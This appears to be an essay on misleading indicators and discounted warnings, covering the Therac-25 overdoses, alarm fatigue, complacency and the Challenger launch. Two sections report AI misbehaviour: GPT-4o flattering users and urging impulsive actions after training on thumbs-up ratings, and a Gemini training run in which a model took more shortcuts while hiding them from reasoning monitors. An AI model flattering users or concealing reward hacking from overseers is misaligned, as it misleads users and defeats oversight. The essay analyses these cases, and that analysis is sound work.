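The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six known cases between June 1985 and January 1987 in which it gave patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal. The record has gaps because, as Leveson notes in *Medical Devices*, nobody officially investigated the accidents. The two accidents in Tyler, Texas, are the best understood, largely because the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, tracked down the cause.

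On 21 March 1986, an operator at the East Texas Cancer Center was preparing to give a patient 180 rads of radiation to the upper back with an electron beam. Out of habit, the operator typed "x" for X-ray, then noticed the slip and changed the "x" to "e". The screen showed the settings as "verified" and the beam as ready. When the operator turned the beam on, the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54".

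A sheet on the side of the machine described this as a "dose input 2" error, and the hospital had no document that explained it further. An AECL technician later testified that it meant the dose had been either too high or too low, so the same code covered both a harmless underdose and a lethal overdose. The rest of the screen indicated an underdose. The dose display read 6 monitor units (the machine's measure of radiation delivered), about 3% of the 202 requested. The machine also classed the stop as a "treatment pause", which indicated a low-priority problem.

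The operator pressed "P" to proceed. Leveson and Turner explain that this was the normal response to a pause. The machine often stopped or delayed treatments, and until then this had only caused inconvenience. It stopped again, displaying the same code and the same low dose. The patient had felt something like an electric shock or hot coffee on the back, and was getting up to find help when the second burst came. The operator could not see or hear this because the treatment room was shielded, the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. Later simulations suggested that the patient, who died five months after the accident, had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second, roughly 90 to 140 times the prescribed dose.

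Hager and the operator eventually found that the fault depended on how fast the operator edited the entry. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets. If the operator changed the mode in that time, one part of the software positioned the equipment for the corrected entry while another kept the beam settings from the original one. The software seems not to have checked that the equipment position and beam settings matched. Much like the valve light at Three Mile Island, "Verified" therefore reassured the operator about the instructions without establishing that the machine had carried them out.

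The low dose reading probably had a different cause, sensor saturation. A sensor that receives far more radiation than it can measure reads too low. When Hager reproduced the fault, he first measured about 804 rads, then realised that the instrument was saturated and that the true figure was above 4,000. An AECL engineer said that the machine's own sensors had also saturated during the accident. If so, the dangerously high dose itself made the display read too low.

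Three weeks after the first Tyler accident, the same operator treated another patient on the same machine, made the same correction and got the same Malfunction 54. This time the intercom was working. The operator heard a loud noise and the patient moaning, ran into the room and then went straight to the physicist, who took the machine out of service. The second patient also died, but the operator did not press "P" again. The sound from the intercom apparently made the difference, although the operator also knew by then what had happened to the first patient. Even so, the operator's quick reaction makes it hard to explain the first accident as carelessness.

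Independent safety circuits are another remedy besides better displays. The Therac-20, an older model, contained the same software error as the Therac-25, but its independent circuits kept the beam off when the settings were wrong, so the error was only a nuisance. At a training centre at the University of Chicago, fuses blew whenever new students started using the Therac-20, and the centre's physicist, Frank Borger, later traced the failures to the error. The Therac-25 relied largely on software to keep the beam off, so safety depended heavily on what an operator could work out from a screen.

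### Good scores for a flattering chatbot

The people who supervise AI models rely on indicators as much as control room crews do. They cannot read every conversation a model has, so they use test scores and user ratings. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT service, noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company finished the release on a Friday, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the old version on Monday.

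OpenAI trains such models partly by reinforcement learning, which scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to produce more answers like the high-scoring ones. The score combines several signals, and for this update OpenAI added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the update's changes had together weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check.

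Before the release, OpenAI compared the new model with the old one on a small group of users and judged the results by aggregate figures, including thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new model had also been trained on this kind of feedback. A model that had learned to please people would therefore do well on the test whether or not it served them better. Goodhart's law closely describes this problem, although OpenAI does not use the term. OpenAI also does not know how much each change contributed.

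Averaging may also have hidden harm to a small share of users. OpenAI's first post about the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million. If the update had encouraged one user in 10,000 to make a dangerous decision, that would have been 50,000 people, and the effect on an average rating would have been too small to notice.

OpenAI's other tests also looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Experienced employees also talk to each new model before release, in what the company calls "vibe checks", and some of them said this one felt slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their remarks against the good scores and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

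### A training run that hid its shortcuts

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers read this reasoning, often with the help of other software, to catch a model taking shortcuts, which means getting a good score without doing the task as intended. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any model Google released, in which training put direct pressure on the written reasoning. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, which anyone using those words to measure honesty would have seen as an improvement.

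Signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end. In a comparable run without the pressure, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the pressure made the model mention them less. The reasoning was still useful at the end, when the model mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts, but it was a poor guide to the trend because mentions of shortcuts had become rarer while shortcuts had become more common.

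This is a clearer example of Goodhart's law than the GPT-4o release, because Google could compare the first measure with a second one taken from the solutions. The second measure is also an indicator, based on features that tend to accompany shortcuts, so Google could have missed some shortcuts. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, quotes Google's policy of not using its monitors' output as a training signal, so that the reasoning remains useful for finding misbehaviour. Mowshowitz thinks that Google's other uses of the monitors have not damaged them much so far, but that, for other reasons, a model's reasoning is becoming harder to monitor.

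### The reply that operators choose what to look at

One objection to this view is that operators usually have more than one indicator and decide which to believe. The commission on the Three Mile Island accident found that the crew relied on the valve light and "did not heed other indications". One was the temperature of the drain pipe below the valve. An emergency procedure gave 200°F as a sign that the valve was open. William Zewe, the shift supervisor, remembered readings of about 230°F, and the recorded figures reached 285°F.

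The crew had an explanation for the hot pipe. It normally ran hot because a valve leaked slightly, and Zewe thought the extra heat was left over from the valve's brief opening. That was reasonable for someone who believed the light. A misleading indicator can also cause people to misinterpret other readings. But leftover heat should fade, so Zewe's explanation became harder to defend as the morning went on.

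The crew also followed up some of the other signs. When a caller from another building reported more than six feet of water in the sump under the reactor, Frederick confirmed the figure on the control room computer. Not knowing where the water came from, and worried that it might be radioactive, Frederick recommended turning off the pumps that were sending it outside. Frederick had checked a second indicator and acted on it, but had not connected the water with the relief valve. A rule to check more instruments would not have helped Frederick make that connection, though better training might have.

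The way the leak ended offers some support for the objection. At 6.22 the crew closed a backup valve, which stopped the loss of water. In one account, Frederick said that a supervisor arriving for the next shift had suggested closing it. If so, a newcomer looking at the same panel quickly saw what the crew had missed for more than two hours, and the display does not fully explain their mistake. But Frederick also testified that the crew closed the valve because they could think of nothing else to try, and the commission did not settle the question. In 1977, operators at Davis-Besse, a plant with the same make of reactor, closed the backup valve about 20 minutes after a similar failure, although they too had misread the rising water level.

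The objection applies less to the Therac-25 operator, who had no second indicator on the day of the first Tyler accident because the video was unplugged and the audio was broken. Whoever let treatment go ahead under those conditions made the choice.

This criticism is strongest against OpenAI, which designed its own indicators and chose to follow the scores despite its testers' doubts. The software developer Willison (2025) called this the biggest mistake in the affair. OpenAI now says that it will block a release because of such doubts even when the user tests look good. It is harder to say how often it should do so, because the company has not published how many earlier updates felt slightly off to someone but turned out to be fine.

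## The view that ignoring frequent false alarms is reasonable

Some researchers argue that operators who ignore a warning system that has given hundreds of false alarms are responding sensibly to a poor signal, and that whoever designed the system is at fault. Such a system gives operators little reason to act on any particular warning, much as a tester who felt uneasy about every update would give OpenAI no reason to block any particular one.

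### Working out how many alarms are real

Designers usually describe an alarm by its hit rate, the share of real faults that set it off, and its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless situations that set it off. Someone who hears the alarm needs to know its predictive value, the share of alarms that signal a real problem. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the predictive value as

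*P* = *bH* / (*bH* + (1 − *b*)*F*),

where *b* is the share of situations that involve a fault, *H* is the hit rate and *F* is the false-alarm rate.

Suppose a fault occurs in 1 of every 1,000 situations, and an alarm catches 99% of faults but also sounds in 5% of harmless situations. In 100,000 situations, the alarm will catch 99 of the 100 faults and sound in 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless situations. Of the 5,094 alarms the operator hears, 99, or about 1.9%, are real. This alarm is as informative as the valve light wired to a sensor on the valve, since both shift the odds by a factor of about 20. Nearly all its alarms are false because faults are rare.

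Even if the alarm caught every fault, its predictive value would rise only to 2.0%. To make half of the alarms real, a designer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.1%. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) point out in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* that even very sensitive detectors with strict thresholds often have a low predictive value.

Whether to respond also depends on the losses from missing a fault and from responding. If a missed fault causes a loss of *L*, ignoring an alarm causes an average loss of *P* × *L*. Responding is better only if it causes a smaller loss, so *L* must be more than 1/*P* times the loss from responding. Here 1/*P* is 5,094/99, or about 51. If the loss from a missed fault is only 30 times the loss from responding, an operator who ignores every alarm does better than one who answers them all.

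At the water works, supplying a whole town with under-treated water is surely more than 51 times as harmful as waking the duty manager. By this calculation, the operator should call even if only one alarm in 50 is real. Calling may not seem worthwhile to the operator, who has to face an irritated manager while the town bears most of the risk. The argument excuses people who ignore alarms only if the calculation includes the consequences for everyone.

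Operators can often check an alarm before they respond in full. Suppose a quick check shows whether the alarm is real and costs a tenth as much as a full response. In the example above, checking is then worthwhile once a missed fault costs about six times as much as a full response. It is therefore worth walking over to check the line for many alarms that do not justify shutting it down.

### Experiments on crying wolf

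The cry-wolf effect is the tendency to respond to alarms more slowly or less often after many false ones. Shlomo Breznitz wrote a book about it in 1984. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate roughly to the percentage of true alarms, a pattern called probability matching. The rest answered nearly all the alarms or nearly none.

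Probability matching is a poor strategy if the operator cannot tell true alarms from false ones. Suppose a quarter of alarms are true and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Ignoring every alarm is right 75% of the time, while answering a random quarter is right only 62.5% of the time (0.25² + 0.75²). By matching, most of the students discounted the alarms but still answered more of them than this calculation justifies. They may have disliked ignoring an alarm completely.

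*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments with 256 participants that varied an alarm's predictive value without changing the quality of the alarm itself. Participants in a simulated chemical plant did sums to order supplies while containers of the finished product passed a checkpoint. When a red light marked a container as faulty, participants had five seconds to send it for rework. The alarm always caught 80% of the faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of the good ones. The researchers changed only how common faulty containers were, which moved the predictive value from 10% to 90%.

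In the first experiment, participants could not check whether an alarm was true. When 10% of alarms were true, they answered about 16% of alarms by the second half of the session. When 70% or more were true, they answered almost all. Of the 35 people whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than nine in ten. Participants in these groups also completed more of their sums. Manzey and colleagues call ignoring alarms a rational choice in these conditions, "albeit not with respect to safety". That qualification matters because the experiment deducted two points for any wrong decision, so a missed fault was no worse than a needless response, which is true in few real plants.

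The second experiment let people check an alarm against accurate data. A check took about eight seconds, during which they could not do sums. Even when nine alarms in ten were false, participants checked most of them, and 98% of their decisions about alarms were correct. No participant ignored nearly all the alarms. But checking reduced their work on the other task. In the groups whose alarms were true half the time or less, people filled about 61 orders on average, compared with 75 in the first experiment.

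Making each check take nearly twice as long had little effect. But when the researchers added a third task, people whose alarms were true 10% of the time went back to ignoring most of them. This is good evidence that false alarms do the most damage when operators cannot check alarms or are too busy to. A plant might therefore gain more by putting the raw reading next to the alarm than by telling operators to take alarms seriously.

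When operators cannot check whether an alarm is real and missing a fault would be serious, Manzey and colleagues recommend requiring a response to every alarm, as airlines usually do with collision-avoidance warnings. They also recommend alarms that indicate how likely a fault is.

### Why air traffic controllers still respond

An automatic system alerts air traffic controllers when two aircraft seem likely to come too close. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, examined the radar records around 495 alerts from actual operations, of which 45% were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no sign that these were true alerts or that the controllers responded more slowly. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. The team's companion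 paper, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, found no link between a centre's false-alert rate and aircraft actually coming too close.

These results fit the laboratory work better than they seem to. The controllers could see the traffic for themselves, and more than half of their alerts were true. In the experiment by Getty and colleagues, people responded quickly when 39% or more of the warnings were true and clearly slowed down only when 25% were true. The controllers' record therefore cannot show how people would treat an alarm that is true 2% of the time.

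Studies of some air traffic alerts have put the share that are false or unnecessary above 90%. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts reviewed 315 conflict alerts from a West African control system and classed 313 as false. In the United States, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 91% of low-altitude warnings for aircraft en route were nuisances. Their estimate relied partly on whether and when controllers responded, so it might include some warnings that controllers were wrong to ignore.

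### Alarm fatigue in hospitals

Alarm fatigue means responding more slowly or less often to alarms after exposure to many that needed no action. Most of the research on it comes from intensive care. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) covers all the monitor data from 461 adults in five intensive care units over 31 days. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms, or about 82,500 a day, counting both sounds and on-screen alerts. Nurse scientists on the study examined 12,671 of the alarms that signaled abnormal heart rhythms. UCSF (2014), the university whose hospital took part, reports that 88.8% of the rhythm alarms were false.

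An alarm can also be correct and still need no action, as when a patient's heart rate crosses a limit for a few seconds and then recovers. The international standard for medical alarms defines an alarm as actionable if staff should intervene within a set time to stop the patient getting worse. According to *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets*, fewer than 23% of intensive care alarms meet that definition. *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* reports that more than 80% need no action and that there are about 820 alarms per patient per day.

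Busy nurses have to ignore some alarms, even though missing one can be fatal. At two minutes each, answering 820 alarms a day for a single patient would take more than 27 hours. If 20% of alarms need action, responding is worthwhile when missing one of those would do more than five times as much harm as a response. By that measure, nurses would seem right to answer every alarm if the harm from a response were fixed. But it grows with every alarm that sounds, because answering one means leaving another patient's alarm for later. This is the best argument that the fault lies with the alarms, and it doesn't assume that anyone has become careless.

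It is harder to show that exposure itself wears people down. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses*, a survey of 70 nurses at a German hospital, found no significant difference in alarm fatigue between those who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer. If fatigue builds up with exposure, there should be a difference. But a survey this small could easily miss a modest one, and it relied on nurses' reports of their own fatigue instead of timing their responses.

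Hospitals have tried many ways to reduce the number of alarms, and *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units* (Ong, Vidanes and colleagues, 2026) reviews such efforts. Another recent review, *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, describes a study by Clemenson and Tellson in which staff adjusted the limits for heart rate and breathing rate by 15%. Alarms that needed no action fell by 43%, and the researchers found no loss of safety. Such a change would save a meaningful amount of time, but if 80% of alarms had needed no action before it, about 70% of the remaining alarms would still need none.

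Fewer alarms can also have a downside. If staff relax a limit too far, the monitor will miss some real problems, and people quickly notice misses. In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, participants whose green lights were right 98% of the time never checked them. When the lights were right 93% of the time, participants checked about 40% of them. If a hospital cuts false alarms but its monitors then miss a few emergencies, nurses may start checking patients whose monitors are silent. That might be good for the patients, but it would use up some of the time saved.

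Much of the research on reducing alarms measures the number of alarms or what nurses do and think, which leaves open whether patients are better off. *Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment*, for example, reports a before-and-after study in two Israeli intensive care units that let nurses set alarm limits without waiting for a doctor. It measured how staff responded to alarms and how they felt about the change. *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment* describes a stronger design, applied to alarms that warn staff when a patient at risk of falling starts to get up. Researchers randomly decided when each of 18 wards would cut back on these alarms and whether it would reduce them or stop using them. Their main measure was how often patients fell, so a trial of this kind can test whether the alarms protect patients.

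### Whether operators were complacent

If operators can be right to ignore an alarm, they can also be right not to check a gauge. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki used this point in 2000 to criticise the idea of complacency. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, quotes their objection that calling behaviour complacent "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals". They argued that complacency means checking too little, so nobody can show that an operator was complacent without first working out how much checking would have been best.

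A simple version of that calculation assumes that faults occur at random, *r* times an hour, that each check costs *k*, and that an undetected fault costs *h* an hour. An operator who checks every *T* hours spends *k*/*T* an hour on checks. A fault goes unnoticed for *T*/2 hours on average, so undetected faults cost *rhT*/2 an hour. The total cost is lowest when

*T* = √(2*k* / *rh*).

If a check costs $1, a fault occurs every 1,000 hours and an undetected fault costs $500 an hour, the operator should check every two hours. If better equipment makes faults 100 times rarer, the best interval is 20 hours. An operator who switches to that interval has adjusted correctly, yet the next fault will run for ten hours on average before anyone sees it. An investigator will find that nobody looked at the gauge for most of a day and may well call this complacency.

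SKYbrary, an aviation safety website, accepts the logic but notes that the best rate of checking is very hard to define in real work. It adds that missing a signal does not prove that someone checked too rarely, because the signal may have been faint or the person may have wanted more evidence before acting.

Operators can still be at fault under Moray and Inagaki's test. The Royal Majesty's GPS had worked well for about three and a half years. When it failed, the officers went 34 hours without a proper cross-check, and the resulting losses were about $7 million. If comparing the GPS with the other navigation system took $5 of an officer's time, and the loss is spread evenly over the 34 hours, the formula gives an interval of about an hour and a quarter between comparisons. The officers were already plotting their position about that often. Even if a comparison had cost 100 times as much,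 it would have been worth making every 12 hours. These figures are very rough, but they would have to be wrong by a large factor to justify waiting 34 hours.

The same objection applies to the complacency experiment of 1993. Participants had other tasks to manage, so a low catch rate alone does not prove that they should have looked at the gauges more. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with one automated task. When the researchers applied their model to earlier data, they found that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it in a way that carried higher penalties. Researchers can therefore define a standard for good monitoring in a laboratory, where they can set the penalties. In their model, the best strategy did not depend on how reliable the automation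 was, but in the formula above it does, so an operator could meet one standard and fail the other.

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, went further and argued that complacency is not a scientific explanation. They said that the word replaces one label with another instead of breaking behaviour into things researchers can measure, that no evidence could prove it wrong, and that people apply it to situations it was never meant to cover. *The danger of losing situation awareness* repeats the psychologist John Flach's warning that such explanations are circular. Investigators say that a crew lost track of the situation because they were complacent, then cite the fact that the crew lost track as evidence that they were complacent.

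The US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects reports from pilots and others, defines complacency as a kind of self-satisfaction that may make people less vigilant because they wrongly assume that all is well (quoted in Gawron, 2019, *Nothing Can Go Wrong*). This definition is weak because an investigator cannot observe self-satisfaction, and after an accident any assumption that all was well looks wrong.

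In 2008 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied to Dekker, Hollnagel and another critic, David Woods. They defended the related ideas of situation awareness (knowing what is going on), mental workload and trust in automation. They argued that researchers can measure all three through behaviour, bodily signs and questionnaires, and can distinguish them from how well someone performs. They also rejected the charge that no evidence could prove these ideas wrong. *Human factors and ergonomics a vital profession for today and the future* (2025) says that their reply "thoroughly debunked" the criticism of situation awareness.

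However, complacency was Dekker and Hollnagel's main example, and it is not one of the three ideas in the reply. A researcher can believe that trust is measurable and still doubt that "complacency" explains anything. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* presents a computer model of the effect and acknowledges that researchers had learned when complacency occurs but had no strong theory of why.

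The idea of complacency seems testable, despite the complaint that nothing could prove it wrong. Gawron describes a study by Prinzel and colleagues in which 40 students filled in a questionnaire meant to measure their potential for complacency, then monitored an automated system. The high scorers did worse, and because the result could have been different, the idea passed a fair test. But the high scorers also did worse at a task they performed by hand and were more prone to boredom, so the questionnaire may have picked out people who are inattentive in general. The study therefore does not fully answer the complaint that "complacency" is a label for something researchers have yet to identify.

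Dekker and Hollnagel proposed paying less attention to inferred states of mind and more to what people do. If a report records that an operator checked a gauge once in 34 hours and gives reasons why once an hour would have been better, calling the operator "complacent" adds nothing useful.

### When people give the warnings

The possible cry-wolf effect has been studied most in weather forecasting, because forecasters repeatedly issue warnings to the same public. They track the false-alarm ratio, which is the share of warnings not followed by a tornado, or one minus the predictive value. About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms.

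In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared tornadoes across the United States from 1986 to 2004. After adjusting for other differences, they found that tornadoes killed and injured more people where recent warnings had more often been false. The effect was large, and it held when they measured the false-alarm ratio over different areas and periods. In the deadly tornado season of 2011, almost 80% of warnings in Birmingham, Alabama, were false. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* quotes James Spann, a forecaster there, who has no doubt that the false alarms killed people.

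Simmons and Sutter inferred from casualties that people had ignored warnings, but did not observe this directly. Places where tornadoes are hard to forecast may also be more dangerous in ways that their statistics do not capture. Later surveys of more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States gave little support to the fear that false alarms make the public complacent, though people may not do in a storm what they say they would do. The casualty figures deserve more weight because they are closer to the outcome that matters, but the question remains open.

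People also differ over what counts as a false alarm, as Trainor (2015) helped to show. If a tornado touches down in open country ten miles away, the forecaster counts the warning as correct, but a family who sheltered in their basement may consider it a false alarm. They might also consider it a near miss and shelter faster next time. Even if every warning for a county were followed by a tornado there, the warnings would have low predictive value for any one house. Sheltering can still be worthwhile, because half an hour in a basement is a small inconvenience compared with a death.

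A colleague who keeps raising concerns is harder to judge than an alarm whose reliability is known, because listeners have to learn from experience how far to trust the colleague. Suppose a manager thinks a new engineer is equally likely to be careful, in which case half of the engineer's warnings are justified, or an alarmist, in which case 2% are. The first warning has a 26% chance of being right. If three warnings in a row prove false, the chance that the engineer is careful falls from 50% to about 12%. A fourth warning then has only about an 8% chance of being right, so a manager who listens to it less closely is reasoning correctly.

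This reasoning depends on the manager having an accurate record of past warnings. If somebody replaced a worn pump after the first warning and nothing went wrong, the manager may count that warning as false even though it was useful. Unlike a simple alarm, an engineer can also give reasons. Manzey's participants checked alarms even when nine in ten were false, as long as checking was easy, so a manager may still listen to an engineer with a poor record who brings evidence that the manager can check in a minute.

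There seems to be no direct evidence on whether repeated warnings about AI make people take later ones less seriously. The tornado research is a poor substitute. A tornado warning names a place and soon expires, so forecasters can quickly score it as right or wrong. Many warnings about AI give no date, and someone who puts the chance of a disaster at one in ten is not proved wrong if it doesn't happen. There is no agreed count of true and false warnings about AI, so a listener who dismisses the latest one because earlier ones did not come true is relying on a predictive value that nobody has calculated.

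## The view that organisations come to accept anomalies as normal

Another explanation for missed or discounted warnings is that whole organisations gradually come to treat real damage as a false alarm, while following their own procedures. Someone who has heard many false alarms has reason to doubt the next one, and engineers sometimes reason the same way about a part that keeps coming back scorched when nothing terrible has happened. But the scorching is real, and a safe return shows only that the part survived that time.

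### How a group comes to accept an anomaly

Diane Vaughan's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its booster rockets, past rubber seals called O-rings. Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), argues that the launch was a disastrous mistake by people who were doing their jobs in the usual way. In Vaughan's account, they had been going through the same steps for years:

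1. Engineers find a sign of possible danger, such as a damaged seal.
2. They officially acknowledge it as a problem.
3. They review the evidence.
4. They officially accept the risk, often with a fix or a calculation of how bad the damage could get.
5. The shuttle flies and comes home.

When the next sign of danger appears, the reviewers compare it with what they accepted last time instead of with the original design. Nobody has to break a rule, and each change can be small. If reviewers accept damage 20% worse at each review than at the one before, after ten reviews they will be accepting more than six times the original amount, although nobody approved a sixfold increase. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance, where "deviance" means a departure from the group's own original standard.

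Vaughan's later paper *System Effects* explains why people inside NASA found the change hard to see. The shuttle was really an experimental craft, and many of its parts behaved unexpectedly on every mission, so a damaged O-ring was one problem among many.

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described a similar drift in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), but in his account it can happen without any reviews. He pictured everyday work as moving within three boundaries. The organisation goes broke if work crosses the first, people have more work than they will put up with if it crosses the second, and the work is no longer safe if it crosses the third. Managers push for lower costs and workers look for easier ways to work, and both pressures move the work toward the safety boundary. People feel cost and effort every day, but they may not find out where the safety boundary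 is until they cross it.

Backup systems make the boundary harder to see. Suppose one operator at the water works skips a weekly cleaning of the chlorine analyser, knowing that the pumps are reliable. Another puts off replacing a worn pump, knowing that the analyser will catch any problem. Neither sees any harm, but each relies on protection that the other has weakened. Rasmussen thought that campaigns for safer behaviour would have to counter these pressures indefinitely. He preferred to make the boundary visible and teach people to cope near it.

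The two accounts suggest different remedies. Vaughan's engineers knew about the damage and argued over it, so they needed a better way to decide what to accept, whereas Rasmussen's workers may never have discussed the risk.

### The damage to the shuttle's seals before 1986

The Rogers Commission, the official inquiry, went through the history of the booster seals flight by flight in its 1986 *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*. Each booster came in sections, and every joint between sections had two O-rings, the second as a backup for the first. Neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the O-rings.

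In a 1977 test, the booster joint opened slightly under pressure, although Thiokol's engineers had expected it to close. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, said that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. Thiokol did not think the opening would cause much trouble and kept the design. Over the next eight years, NASA and Thiokol accepted a series of worse results.

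| Date | What engineers found | How they dealt with it |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a primary O-ring | Nobody raised it at the senior review before the next flight |
| 1982 | Tests convinced Marshall's managers that the backup O-ring might not work once the joint opened | They reclassified the joint as having no dependable backup, and NASA waived its rule requiring one |
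| February 1984 | Gas had eroded two more primary O-rings | They calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches, and an O-ring had sealed in a test with 0.095 inches missing |
| January 1985 | After the coldest launch so far, soot had passed a primary O-ring and heat had reached its backup | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but is acceptable" |
| June 1985 | A primary O-ring where the nozzle attaches had never sealed and had lost 0.171 inches | Marshall put a formal constraint on launches, and its booster manager waived it for the next six flights |

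The 1984 calculation left a margin of about 5%. A year later, the erosion in the nozzle joint was nearly twice the calculated maximum. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, pointed out that this result should have cast doubt on the calculation for the other joints too. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, replied that the calculation assumed the ring would seal, and this ring had never sealed. A leak test at too low a pressure had probably missed the fault, so NASA raised the test pressure.

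That fix had a serious drawback, because the air that technicians pumped in for the leak test could blow holes in the putty that protected the O-rings from hot gas. Gas then came through the holes in concentrated jets. As NASA raised the test pressure on the nozzle joint from 50 to 100 and then 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with O-ring damage there rose from 12% to 56% to 88%. Engineers at both organisations knew about the holes, but they wanted to be sure that the seals passed the test. This sensible check therefore made the damage more common, and people accept damage more easily when they see it often.

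More senior reviews also received less of the evidence. After the cold flight of January 1985, Thiokol gave Marshall an 18-page analysis that warned about low temperatures. The most senior review received one page, which did not mention temperature. Vaughan calls this loss of information between layers of an organisation "structural secrecy", according to NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006).

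In December 1985 Thiokol asked NASA to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, although nobody had solved it. Brian Russell, the Thiokol engineer who drafted the request, told the commission he wrote it because someone had asked him to. Staff at Marshall marked the problem as closed five days before Challenger's launch. Mulloy later called the closure an error.

### The night before the launch

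On the afternoon of 27 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the temperature would be about 26°F at launch time the next morning. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F. That evening the engineers held a telephone conference with NASA managers at Marshall and at the launch site in Florida.

Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, said that after the 53°F flight they found gas had got past the primary O-ring in two joints and blackened the grease behind it, over an 80-degree arc in one joint and a 110-degree arc in the other. Cold rubber is stiff, so the rings might be too slow to seal. In Thiokol's bench tests, an O-ring at 100°F kept touching the metal as the gap opened. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had still not regained contact after ten minutes.

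The evidence was mixed. Soot had also passed an O-ring on a flight at 75°F, though Boisjoly said there was less of it. Mulloy cited two tests in which an O-ring sealed at 30°F, but neither test used an actual joint. Boisjoly could not quantify the danger when asked.

Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy complained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule the night before a launch, after 24 flights without one, and that NASA might have to wait until April to meet it.

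Thiokol's people asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept objecting until they felt nobody was listening. A senior vice president, Jerald Mason, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then agreed to recommend a launch, and no engineer spoke in favour of it.

Lund later told the Rogers Commission that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that it was ready to fly. That night the managers found themselves trying to prove that the motor would not work, and they couldn't. The evidence was so thin that the outcome depended heavily on whether they had to prove the motor safe or unsafe. Suppose the data were consistent with any chance of failure between 1% and 30%. Two people who agreed about every chart would still decide differently if one needed proof of safety to launch and the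 other needed proof of danger to delay.

The engineers' limit also fits Vaughan's account. They chose 53°F because it was the coldest they had flown, yet that flight had produced the worst soot. Boisjoly testified that he had been comfortable flying within past experience. So even the strongest opponents of the launch were using damage they had already accepted as their baseline, which made their limit easier to attack. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, could see why NASA questioned 53°F, but not why it would accept anything below 40°F, the lowest temperature for which he understood the motor to be qualified.

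The flight records contained better evidence. The managers compared temperatures only for flights with damage to the joints between sections. Those temperatures ranged from 53°F to 75°F and showed no pattern. When the commission added the undamaged flights, it found damage on three of 20 flights at 66°F or warmer and on all four at 63°F or colder. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300.

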